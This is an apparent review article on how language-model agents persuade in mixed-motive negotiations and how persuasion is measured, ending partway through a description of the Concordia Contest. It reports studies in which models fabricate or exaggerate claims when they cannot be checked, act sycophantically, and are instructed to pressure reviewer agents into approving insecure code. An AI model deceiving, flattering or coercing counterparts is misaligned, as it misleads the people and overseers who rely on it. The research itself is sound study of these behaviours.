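# Persuasion by language-model agents when interests partly conflict: the evidence and how it is measured

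## What persuasion is when interests partly conflict

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another party believes or wants, and so what it does, through information, argument or framing. Lawyers, sellers, lobbyists and union organisers do it for a living, and some computer programs now do it too. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) gives the example of health insurance, where hospitals use AI agents to write persuasive claims and insurers use other agents to screen them. Their interests partly conflict because both sides want valid claims settled but differ over the doubtful ones.

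A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It becomes an agent when it pursues a goal over several turns, sending messages and taking actions such as placing a bid or casting a vote. To do this, it needs a scaffold, which is the code and prompts that give it memory, planning steps and a way to act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines such agents as language models combined with software scaffolding. We say an agent "wants" a low price when its instructions, or the points it earns, favour one.

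### Mixed motives

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties can gain by agreeing, but they want different agreements or are tempted to let others bear the burden.

The sale of a used van is an example of the first kind. The seller will accept anything above 60 and the buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so both want a sale, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. Their total gain from a sale, called the surplus, is 40. At a price of 80 each party gets 20 of it, while at 95 the seller gets 35 and the buyer gets 5.

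A strike is an example of the other kind. It wins higher pay for everyone at the plant, but only if enough workers join, and those who join lose wages while it lasts. If too few join, the strikers lose wages and get no raise, but a worker who stays on the job while enough others strike gets the raise without losing any wages. So an organiser has to change what each worker expects the others to do, and how hard that is depends greatly on how many strikers are needed.

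Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) moved game theory away from contests like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and towards cases where interests partly conflict. According to the Nobel Prize background paper (2005) on his work, Schelling emphasised that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. This can be true even of agents within a single organisation. Reid and colleagues count mixed motives among the ways such a group can fail, since agents that each pursue a sensible objective may produce a result that is worse for the whole.

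### Four ways to the same price

Suppose the buyer and seller of the van would have settled at 80 if left to haggle, but the sale closes at 85. How did the seller get the extra 5?

She may have persuaded the buyer by showing him that similar vans had recently sold for 85 to 90, so that he revised his estimate of what he would have to pay elsewhere. She may have made a better offer by adding winter tyres that cost her 2 and are worth 10 to him. In that case her gain is 23 instead of 20, his is 25, and his opinion of the van and the market has not changed. She may have deceived him by inventing a rival bid of 84. Or she may have threatened to end the negotiation and keep the van unless he paid 85 by noon. The final price is the same in all four cases, so an outcome score based on price would not distinguish them.

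Persuasion changes how the counterpart sees the consequences of its choices, whereas offers and threats change the consequences themselves. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds this distinction into its model by assuming that the persuader cannot pay the counterpart or otherwise affect its payoffs. Real negotiators use both tools. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) treats them as substitutes and concludes that, in a repeated relationship, the persuader pays only after it has exhausted what information can do.

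If the seller carries out her threat to keep the van, she loses the sale too, so the buyer has reason to doubt her unless she has somehow made it hard for herself to back down. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments. This ability also matters for persuasion.

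Deception is harder to separate from persuasion because it also works by changing beliefs. The difference is that a deceiver tries to make the counterpart believe something false. Mahmud and colleagues distinguish fabrication, which misstates facts the counterpart could check, from exaggeration, which misstates facts it could not check, and from omission, which leaves facts out. Omission is a borderline case. A seller who shows three high sales but doesn't mention two low ones has said nothing untrue, and whether she has persuaded or deceived depends on how much one thinks she should have disclosed.

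The same distinctions apply to the strike. An organiser may get a worker to join by describing what a strike won at a neighbouring plant, promising strike pay, exaggerating how many colleagues have signed up, or warning that nobody will speak to those who stay at work.

### Why talk is weak when interests diverge

The seller of the van can announce that she will not go below 80. She would like the buyer to believe this whether her limit is 80 or 60, so he learns little from hearing it. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk, because sending it does not itself change either side's payoff, it binds nobody, and nobody can verify it.

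In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such talk can carry. In the simplest version of their model, only the persuader knows the "state", a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The persuader sends a message, and the counterpart then picks a number as its action. The counterpart's ideal action equals the state, while the persuader's exceeds it by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both know. Each party loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a president and an adviser on military spending agree that a graver conflict calls for more money, but the adviser always wants somewhat more than the president does.

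If the counterpart took reports at face value, the persuader would have a reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.05, a persuader who saw a state of 0.30 would report 0.35 and get exactly the action it wanted. A rational counterpart knows this and doesn't take reports at face value. At the other extreme, the counterpart ignores every message, so the persuader has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this "babbling", and it is always an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither party can do better by changing only its own.

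Between the two extremes, vague messages can be credible. Suppose the persuader can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some state t. The counterpart responds to "low" with the middle of the lower range, t/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. This works only if a persuader who sees exactly t is indifferent between the two actions, so its ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between them, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 1/20, the line falls at 0.4 and the counterpart's actions are 0.2 and 0.7. A persuader who sees 0.39 has an ideal action of 0.44. "High" covers such a wide range that the response to it would overshoot this ideal by 0.26, while the response to "low" would fall short by 0.24, so the persuader does better with the truth.

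With more messages, the same reasoning makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If N ranges are to fit between 0 and 1, the lowest must have length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, which is positive only when

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The most informative equilibrium uses the largest N that satisfies this inequality. For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 when N is 3 and 1.2 when N is 4, so the persuader has three distinguishable messages, one each for states from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. For b = 1/4, the left-hand side reaches 1 when N is 2, so at that bias or above, the counterpart learns nothing from any message.

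Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk* that, with squared losses, the persuader and the counterpart both prefer the more informative equilibrium. When b is 1/20, the counterpart's average squared error is 0.083 under babbling and about 0.016 with three messages. The persuader's average loss is that error plus b². If the persuader could commit to telling the truth, it would lose only b², or 0.0025. Better wording does not achieve this, because the persuader could also use any phrase that would convince the counterpart of true news when the news is false.

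The model has one state and one action, which makes it hard for talk to be credible. Wolitzky gives a counterexample, due to the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller with an obvious interest is believable. She has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. His values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller knows what the goods are worth to him and cares only that he buys. If she says nothing, he expects a value of 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If she tells him which good is better, he expects a value of 2/3 from it and buys with probability 2/3. He can believe her because she earns the same whichever good he picks. Persuasion can therefore work on the parts of a deal where the persuader has no reason to misrepresent the truth, and a negotiation over several issues usually has some,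 while haggling over a single price offers few.

### Persuasion with commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow reached a very different conclusion by changing one assumption. In their model, the persuader chooses what evidence to produce before anyone knows how it will come out, and can neither distort nor conceal the result.

In their example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the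 defendant is innocent. Otherwise it points to innocence.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 of the guilty get a result of "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent. Among those 60, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. Her reasoning is correct throughout, yet she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

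Without the commitment, the prosecutor gains nothing. If he could read the result privately and then report whatever he liked, he would report "guilty" all 100 times, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. The conviction rate would fall from 60 percent to zero, even though the facts, the judge and the prosecutor's eloquence are the same in both versions.

The example also shows that persuasion cannot shift a rational counterpart's beliefs on average. The judge's estimate of guilt ends at one half in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages to the 30 percent she started from. This holds for any investigation, because if she expected to be more convinced tomorrow, she should already be more convinced today. The prosecutor still gains because the judge convicts once her estimate reaches one half, and he brings as many cases as possible just up to that threshold.

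*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses Bayesian persuasion as its framework for testing language-model agents. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue that cheap talk is the better model, because such advisers speak after they have seen the facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. Cheap talk seems the better fit for an agent typing messages into a negotiation. Commitment can come from outside the conversation, as when the seller of the van books an inspection and has the garage send the report straight to the buyer.

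A persuader that fails to convince a rational, suspicious counterpart therefore doesn't necessarily lack skill. When the bias is large and nobody can check the claims, even the best possible persuader would fail. To count a failure against the persuader, we have to know that another message available to it at the time would have done better.

### Do real speakers behave this way?

That defence of the persuader depends on the counterpart being rational and suspicious, but people are only partly so. According to the summary of laboratory experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), senders in these games reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

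Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the persuader in the Crawford and Sobel game and collected 39,569 messages. The table compares the information in those messages with the most that any equilibrium allows, on a scale where 1 means that the message fully reveals the state and 0 means that it carries no information about it. The pooled figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

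| Bias b | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly announced the state with their bias added on top. A counterpart who notices this can subtract the bias and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. They may still have been capable of the equilibrium strategy, which is to report only a range that contains the state. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, although it may have remembered the textbook formula instead of deriving it. Reporting ranges would not have helped the models here, because the counterpart was a statistical procedure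 already fitted to each model's messages, and against such a counterpart the equilibrium strategy leaves the persuader worse off than telling the truth.

Models were less transparent in a richer game by Mahmud and colleagues, in which agents argued for job applicants, insurance claims and used cars before a counterpart with a limited budget for checking facts. The researchers then replayed the game under different rules with one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as persuader and GPT-5-mini as counterpart. When the counterpart saw the truth about every attribute the persuader mentioned, the persuader largely stopped fabricating and began leaving out unfavourable facts. When claims were free and the counterpart could not check them, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. The counterpart's estimates became less accurate, and it grew more suspicious of all claims, including true ones.

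## How persuasion is scored, and what each score can mistake for it

Researchers cannot observe persuasion directly, so they infer it from measures such as how often the parties reach a deal, how the deal divides the gain, or what view an agent states when asked. Each of these scores can rise without any persuasion.

### Scores taken from the deal

The simplest is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in an agreement:

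deal rate = agreements / negotiations

Deal rate depends on the price a seller will accept as well as on how persuasive she is. A van seller can have a deal rate close to 100 percent without persuading anyone if she accepts every offer above her limit of 60. If she holds out for 95, her deal rate will be low, even if she persuaded every buyer who did pay.

The share of surplus shows who did better out of a deal. With limits of 60 and 100 and a price of p,

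seller's share = (p − 60) / (100 − 60)

At a price of 90, the seller gets 30 of the 40, or 75 percent. The formula gives no value when the negotiation fails, so a study has to leave failures out or count them as zero. If it counts them as zero, then

average share = deal rate × average share among the deals

If sellers will accept no less than 60 and buyers will pay up to 100, a seller who always settles at 80 averages 50 percent of the available surplus. A seller who gets 90 from two buyers out of three and loses the third has the same average, although the two behave differently. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff when agents negotiated meeting times for their users. Agents instructed to persuade or coerce did better in the deals they closed, but lost most of that gain to negotiations that broke down.

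Joint gain adds up what both parties get over no deal:

joint gain = (p − 60) + (100 − p) = 40

When the parties negotiate only over price, every deal has the same joint gain, because the price cancels out when their gains are added. The measure becomes useful when they can trade other things too. Including winter tyres that cost the seller 2 and are worth 10 to the buyer adds 8, raising the joint gain to 48. But a high joint gain shows only that the parties found a good trade, not that the seller persuaded the buyer, who may have asked for the tyres himself.

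In another kind of test, one agent holds some money and another asks for it. The score is the amount transferred, usually as a share:

share transferred = amount given / amount held

If a holder gives away $60, either the requester was persuasive or the holder was easy to persuade. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) attributes 46.7 percent of the variation in transfers to the holder and 2.1 percent to the requester.

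The van sale raises the same doubt. Suppose the seller and an ordinary buyer would settle at 80 if she made no special effort. The table shows five ways the price could reach 90 instead. Its last column gives the buyer's answer when asked, away from the seller, what a similar van would cost elsewhere.

| How the price came to be 90 | Seller's share | Joint gain | Change from the price this buyer would otherwise pay | Buyer's estimate of the price elsewhere |
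|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller shows records of recent sales at 90 to 95 | 75% | 40 | +10 | Rises |
| Buyer is generous and offers 90 unprompted | 75% | 40 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Seller adds winter tyres | 58% | 48 | +10 | Unchanged |
| Seller threatens to keep the van | 75% | 40 | +10 | Unchanged |
| Seller shows forged records of sales at 90 to 95 | 75% | 40 | +10 | Rises |

A good argument, a generous buyer, a threat and a forgery all give the seller the same share. To identify the generous buyer, we have to know what he would have paid anyway, because his 90 would look like persuasion if we compared it with the ordinary buyer's 80. The buyer's estimate then distinguishes the argument from the threat and the tyres. No column distinguishes the true records from the forged ones, so somebody has to check the records.

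A contest has the same problem if it labels some scenarios as tests of persuasion and averages their outcome scores. An outcome score measures only how good the final result is for one party, whatever caused it.

### Comparing with a run without the attempt

A baseline run repeats the scenario without the persuasion attempt. The score is a difference:

effect = average result with the attempt − average result without it

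Smith and colleagues used this design to study agents that review other agents' work. One agent asks for approval of, say, a piece of code with a security flaw, and a reviewer decides under a written policy that gives it grounds to refuse. For each pairing of models in each scenario, the researchers planned 100 runs in which they told the first agent to influence the reviewer and 100 in which they did not. They then fitted the equation

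y = β + τT + α + error

where y is 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if it refuses, T is 1 in the runs with the instruction, and α adjusts for the scenario. The number they wanted is τ, the rise in the approval rate. They also estimated the effect separately for runs in which the agent really did attempt what they had told it to do.

The runs with the instruction also allowed more chances for approval. A baseline run stopped at the reviewer's first decision, while a run with the instruction continued after a refusal, for up to four messages from each side. Suppose a reviewer approves one time in ten at random, whatever it hears. It would approve 10 percent of proposals with one chance and 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴) with four independent chances, a rise of 24 points without any persuasion. Smith and colleagues point out that their estimates include this effect of extra chances. A real reviewer sees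 its earlier refusals and will tend to repeat them, so the distortion is probably much smaller than 24 points.

In the same study, instructions to persuade raised approval by 19 points on average, and instructions to coerce raised it by just under 6. Both sets of runs gave reviewers the same extra chances to approve, so unless threats made reviewers more likely to refuse, the extra chances explain at most about 6 of the 19 points.

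The measured effect also depends on what the baseline agent does. In the scheduling negotiations, the baseline agent was told to bargain fairly, so the effect is what an instruction to influence adds to ordinary bargaining, which already contains arguments. A comparison with an agent that could only send offers would also include the effect of those ordinary arguments.

### Asking the counterpart what it thinks

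A belief probe is a question put to an agent outside the conversation to find out what position it now reports. In its simplest use it yields a flip rate:

flip rate = cases in which the answer changes to the persuader's / all cases

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, report three rates. The persuasion rate is the share of counterparts that adopt the persuader's answer, the remain rate is the share that keep their own, and an "other" rate covers the rest. This split avoids counting a counterpart as persuaded when it gets confused and switches to a third answer.

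Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, measured resistance instead. They put 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and hateful language to six models, then sent misleading messages written by GPT-4o. After each message they asked the question again in a separate prompt and left the answer out of the conversation, so that it could not influence later turns. Their score was

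robustness = 100 − percentage of all questions answered rightly at first and wrongly by the fourth message

Average robustness across the three subjects ranged from 3.5 for Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, to 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini. The formula favors models that start with fewer correct answers, because they have fewer to lose. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons all 60 answers scores 40, the same as a model that answers all 100 correctly and abandons 60.

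A flip rate does not show whether the counterpart was right to change its answer. Tan, Chin and colleagues, in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, therefore count changes towards misinformation separately from changes towards valid corrections. A model that never changes its answer would score well on resisting misinformation but badly on accepting corrections.

Another problem is that a success rate depends on both the persuader and the listener. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the persuader's ability as its success rate and the listener's resistance as one minus that rate. A rate of 70 percent could then mean a strong persuader or a weak listener. To tell which, researchers need to test several persuaders against the same listeners, as in a round robin, where every agent meets every other.

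Some probes record how far an opinion moved as well as whether it crossed a line. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had counterparts rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 and scored each conversation as

(final − initial) / (5 − initial) if agreement rose

(final − initial) / (initial − 1) if agreement fell

A move from 2 to 3 counts as one third, and a move from 4 to 5 counts as 1 because the counterpart could go no higher. This puts different starting points on one scale, but it also makes random changes look like persuasion. Suppose a counterpart starts at 4 and is equally likely to end one point higher or lower, whatever the persuader writes. It scores +1 half the time and −1/3 the other half, for an average of +1/3. A counterpart that starts at 2 and varies in the same way averages −1/3. On the opinion claims, the starting scores were concentrated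 at 2 and 4.

Where researchers can read the probability a model gives to each possible answer, they can detect smaller movements. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of agents that post to one another in a network, uses seven answers and computes

b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6

where pₖ is the probability of answer k. An agent evenly split between answers 4 and 5 gets 0.58, whereas a flip rate would record only whichever of the two it picked.

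Another approach compares the whole pattern of answers before and after. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this by measuring how far each pattern lies from the average of the two. If P is the pattern before, Q the pattern after and M their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) asked each counterpart five differently worded questions about a statement, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and rescaled the five scores to add up to 1. In Roy's illustration, a counterpart's scores change from 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9. The divergence between the two rescaled sets, using natural logarithms, is 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 0.69 (no overlap).

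If the two sets of scores change places, the divergence is still 0.17, so an argument that moves the counterpart away from the persuader's position scores as highly as one that moves it closer. Roy chose this symmetric measure to capture the size of the change. But Roy also let persuaders choose, in keeping with their assigned characters, whether to argue for or against each statement. The resulting ranking shows which models change others' answers most. Showing which of them persuade would also require checking the direction of the change.

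### Ratings and grades

Tournaments often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If agents A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the game its rating becomes R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. An agent rated 200 points above its opponent should score 0.76 per game.

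To rate negotiating agents with Elo, a tournament's organisers must decide what counts as a win. Suppose the winner is whoever gets more than half of the surplus, and a failed negotiation is a draw. An agent that always insists on more than half can then never lose. It beats agents that give in and draws with the rest, so its rating can rise even if it never gives a reason for its demands. Elo also combines persuading and holding out in a single number, which is meaningful only relative to the other agents in the tournament.

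An LLM judge is a language model that reads transcripts and records or grades what happened. The persuasion score is then the average grade:

judge score = sum of grades / number of conversations

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses a judge to grade effectiveness from 1 to 5. A persuader gets a 3 for offering reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and showing flexibility, all of which it can do without changing the counterpart's position.

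Judges are also poor at predicting what will persuade people. Bozdag and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B pairs of arguments from an earlier experiment with human readers and asked which was more persuasive. The models picked the argument that had worked better on people 49 to 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Even on pairs with a large difference in effect, they were right only about 55 percent of the time. Current models may do better. Judges are more dependable when they only have to identify the position a speaker has ended up with. On that task, GPT-4o matched the counterparts' own reports in 95 percent of conversations about opinions and 87 percent of those about false claims.

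### How much of a change of opinion is due to the argument

Most studies of persuasion between models use belief probes or judges' verdicts on matters of opinion or fact, and their results often suggest that the choice of persuader matters little. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models differ far more in how easily they yield than in how well they persuade. Bozdag and colleagues had models try to persuade one another in a round robin on 961 opinion claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective persuaders, roughly 30 percent ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, and the ranking held across settings. How easily a model yielded depended much more on the subject. GPT-4o resisted misinformation over 50 percent better than Llama-3.3-70B did, but it was quite flexible on matters of opinion. Bozdag and colleagues later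 found that o4-mini both persuades and resists persuasion well.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, suggest why persuaders might look so alike. They had a model play a user who argued one side of a contested topic, such as the death penalty or a wealth tax, for five turns with an AI assistant. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Three models of different strength took turns as the user: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model. When the user argued for neither side, an assistant stayed neutral on some topics and took a position on others. The researchers compared these two groups of topics, with the user arguing against the assistant's position in the second group.

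| Where the counterpart started | Conversations per persuader | Won over by Opus 4.6 | Won over by Haiku 4.5 | Won over by Sabiazinho-4 | Gap between strongest and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 110 | 83.6% | 80.9% | 77.3% | 6.3 points |
| Committed to the other side | 198 to 200 | 71.0% | 59.3% | 58.6% | 12.4 points |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that almost any persuader can sway a counterpart who has no opinion, but changing an existing opinion takes better arguments, so tests with neutral counterparts understate differences in skill. This explanation is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Treating the conversations as independent gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points either way for the 6.3-point gap and about 9 points for the 12.4-point gap. The larger gap is therefore unlikely to be chance. It is much less certain that this gap is really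 larger than the other, because they differ by 6 points with a margin of about 14. All three persuaders faced the same topics and assistants, which may narrow these margins somewhat.

The 58.6 percent figure may be more striking, because it means a small model talked assistants out of their stated position in more than half of its attempts. Something besides good arguments may have moved them.

Agreeableness may be counted as persuasion. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant sides with whoever it is talking to. Nogueira and colleagues counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it endorsed the claim to a user who favoured it and rejected the claim to a user who opposed it. The median assistant did this on 50 percent of topics when users asked for its opinion, and on 79 percent when users argued their side without asking. Rates ranged from 8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to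 95 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Against the three most resistant assistants, all three persuaders succeeded in only 6 to 27 percent of their attempts. A persuader's flip rate thus depends heavily on which assistants it is tested against.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of an argument's effect comes from its content. One model, the counterpart, first answered a multiple-choice exam question correctly and then saw an argument for a wrong answer from another model, the persuader. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers varied whether the counterpart saw the persuader's reasoning along with its argument. In the detailed comparison, Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B was the counterpart.

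| What accompanied the argument | Counterparts that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding did nearly as well as reasoning, and repetition did better. Longer padding helped more, with the rate rising from 47.0 percent at 20 tokens (word fragments) to 67.8 percent at 1,000. Content still mattered, since arguments with mismatched reasoning were less effective than arguments with none. The results come from two small models, and the right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. When the researchers reversed the letters, the pattern across models held but the rates changed. Even so, a study that credited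 good reasoning with the whole 19.5-point gain in these two models would have been wrong about most of it.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, 82.5 percent of the changes in Llama 3.2-3B's answers came after the first message. Such early changes also suggest that the model was complying with the message more than evaluating it.

Agreement can also shift unnoticed to a different claim. In one of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations, the persuader had to defend the claim that a watched pot never boils. It retreated to saying that waiting feels longer when you watch, and the counterpart agreed with that. In another, Llama-3.3-70B reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, because the claim could make learning about nutrition fun if presented as a humorous exaggeration and followed by the facts. The researchers tested for such cases by having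 the counterpart choose among written-out positions on the original claim. On false claims, GPT-4o-mini's choice was consistent with its reported agreement 98 percent of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B's only 69 percent. When the final question restated the false claim, average agreement was lower than counterparts had reported during the conversation.

**Drift** is movement toward a side without any argument for it. When the user in Nogueira and colleagues' study kept pressing for an opinion but favoured neither side, assistants took a side in 96 percent of conversations by the fourth turn. A study that included only users who argued in favour, and counted every move from neutral to agreement as successful persuasion, would attribute some of this drift to the arguments.

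Part of the drift is random. The researchers ran 148 of these conversations twice with identical settings and got the same verdict 79 percent of the time. They had used a single verdict to class each assistant as neutral or committed on a topic, so some of the assistants they later counted as persuaded would have given a different verdict anyway. Bozdag and colleagues found similar instability in starting opinions. They asked each counterpart for its opinion five more times and compared the most common answer with the one recorded at the start. The two matched on 66 percent of claims for GPT-4o and 16 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's recorded score differed from its average by 1.1 points on the five-point scale, enough to hide most persuasion effects.

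**The model's prior view** is the answer it would give with no conversation and no assigned character. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measures this view first, then assigns agents starting opinions based on their position in the network instead. With one persuader, opinions generally moved away from the prior view and towards the persuader. With two persuaders on opposite sides, opinions ended much closer to the prior view. So if an experimenter assigns a model to doubt a claim it would otherwise accept, the model may return to its prior view, and the experimenter may mistake this for persuasion.

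Having persuaders argue both sides of every claim helps separate their effect from the counterpart's drift towards its prior view. For example, if a counterpart starts at 0.5, it might rise to 0.8 when the persuader argues in favour and fall to 0.4 when it argues against. Half the difference between the two movements, (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, is the persuader's effect. Half their sum, (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1, is the drift. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good arguments. It also can't distinguish persuasion from agreeableness, because an agreeable counterpart follows the persuader in both directions. To measure agreeableness, researchers need a third kind of run in which the persuader states its conclusion at the same length but gives no reasons.

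**Judge error** is smaller than the noise in the conversations themselves. Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge the same 300 conversations. Any two judges agreed on 78 to 90 percent of the conversations, and all four agreed on 70 percent. When the researchers reworded their usual judge's instructions, it gave the same verdict 92 percent of the time. But the judges disagreed mostly about whether an assistant was neutral or leaned slightly to one side. An assistant that starts neutral counts as persuaded once it crosses that boundary, so judge error distorts the first row of the results more than the second.

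### When the counterpart has something to lose

In most of these studies, the counterpart gives up nothing by agreeing. For example, an assistant persuaded to support a wealth tax doesn't have to pay it. But a buyer persuaded to pay 90 instead of 80 loses 10, and his instructions are to care about that loss, so different errors matter when scoring persuasion in a negotiation.

Agreeableness remains the most serious confound, because an agreeable negotiator makes generous concessions that can be mistaken for the effect of persuasion. The opinion studies cannot show how much of this agreeableness remains when conceding means giving something up. People, at least, can still be persuaded when they have something at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader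 argued for particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human persuaders who had their own incentives, whether the answers it argued for were right or wrong, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy. The direct test of whether a language-model buyer is responding to the seller's argument is to give the same buyer that argument in some runs and a request of equal length with no argument in others.

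Drift matters almost as much, because each further turn gives a buyer another chance to accept. Acceptance ends the negotiation, so a momentary lapse becomes the final result, whereas a participant in an opinion study could still change back. Baseline runs therefore need the same number of turns and the same deadline as the runs they are compared with.

Prior views on the topic matter less because the instructions fix what each side wants, but views about fairness may affect the result instead. A buyer who thinks an even split is right may open at 65 and move to 80 regardless of what the seller writes. If persuasion is scored by how far the buyer moved from his opening offer, that change would be wrongly attributed to the seller.

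Judge error matters least when the rules of the game determine the payoffs. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, it accounts for 0.7 percent of the variation in outcomes. It matters more when researchers want to know why a price moved, because someone then has to distinguish arguments from lies and threats. Smith and colleagues used LLM judges for part of this sorting.

In a negotiation, belief probes alone do not show whether the persuader succeeded. A buyer may accept that similar vans cost 95 and still refuse to pay 90, hoping the seller will give way first. Another may not believe the claim but pay 90 because he needs a van by Friday. Evidence of persuasion therefore requires both the belief and the price to move more than they do in a baseline run with the same buyer.

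## The case that agents lack persuasive skill, from the Concordia Contest

The claim that language-model agents are poor persuaders rests largely on the Concordia Contest, held in late 2024 as part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The results appeared in the conference's proceedings a year later. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly in scenarios that required persuading others or enforcing norms.

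### How the contest worked

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Each team wrote only the scaffold. The organisers gave everyone the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so that teams with more money couldn't win by using a better one. It was a small model even in 2024, and the organisers chose it because it performed best for its price. They also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. The contest therefore compares scaffolds and doesn't show how persuasion differs between models.

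Concordia, the software behind the contest, runs stories in text. Its developers took inspiration from tabletop role-playing games (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*). In these games, one participant, the game master, describes the scene and rules on what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a language model. An agent receives a description of its situation and writes what its character tries to do, and the game master decides what follows. For example, if a worker tries to talk a colleague into striking, the game master passes on the attempt and later works out the results of the day's choices. Each character also has memories, a personality and a social position, which the teams could not know in advance.

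There were five environments. Before the competition began, the organisers gave each one tags for the abilities they expected it to require.

| Environment | What the characters do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in a series of small games that tempt them to exploit one another | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, convention following |
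| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wage, under pressure from an organiser and a boss | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
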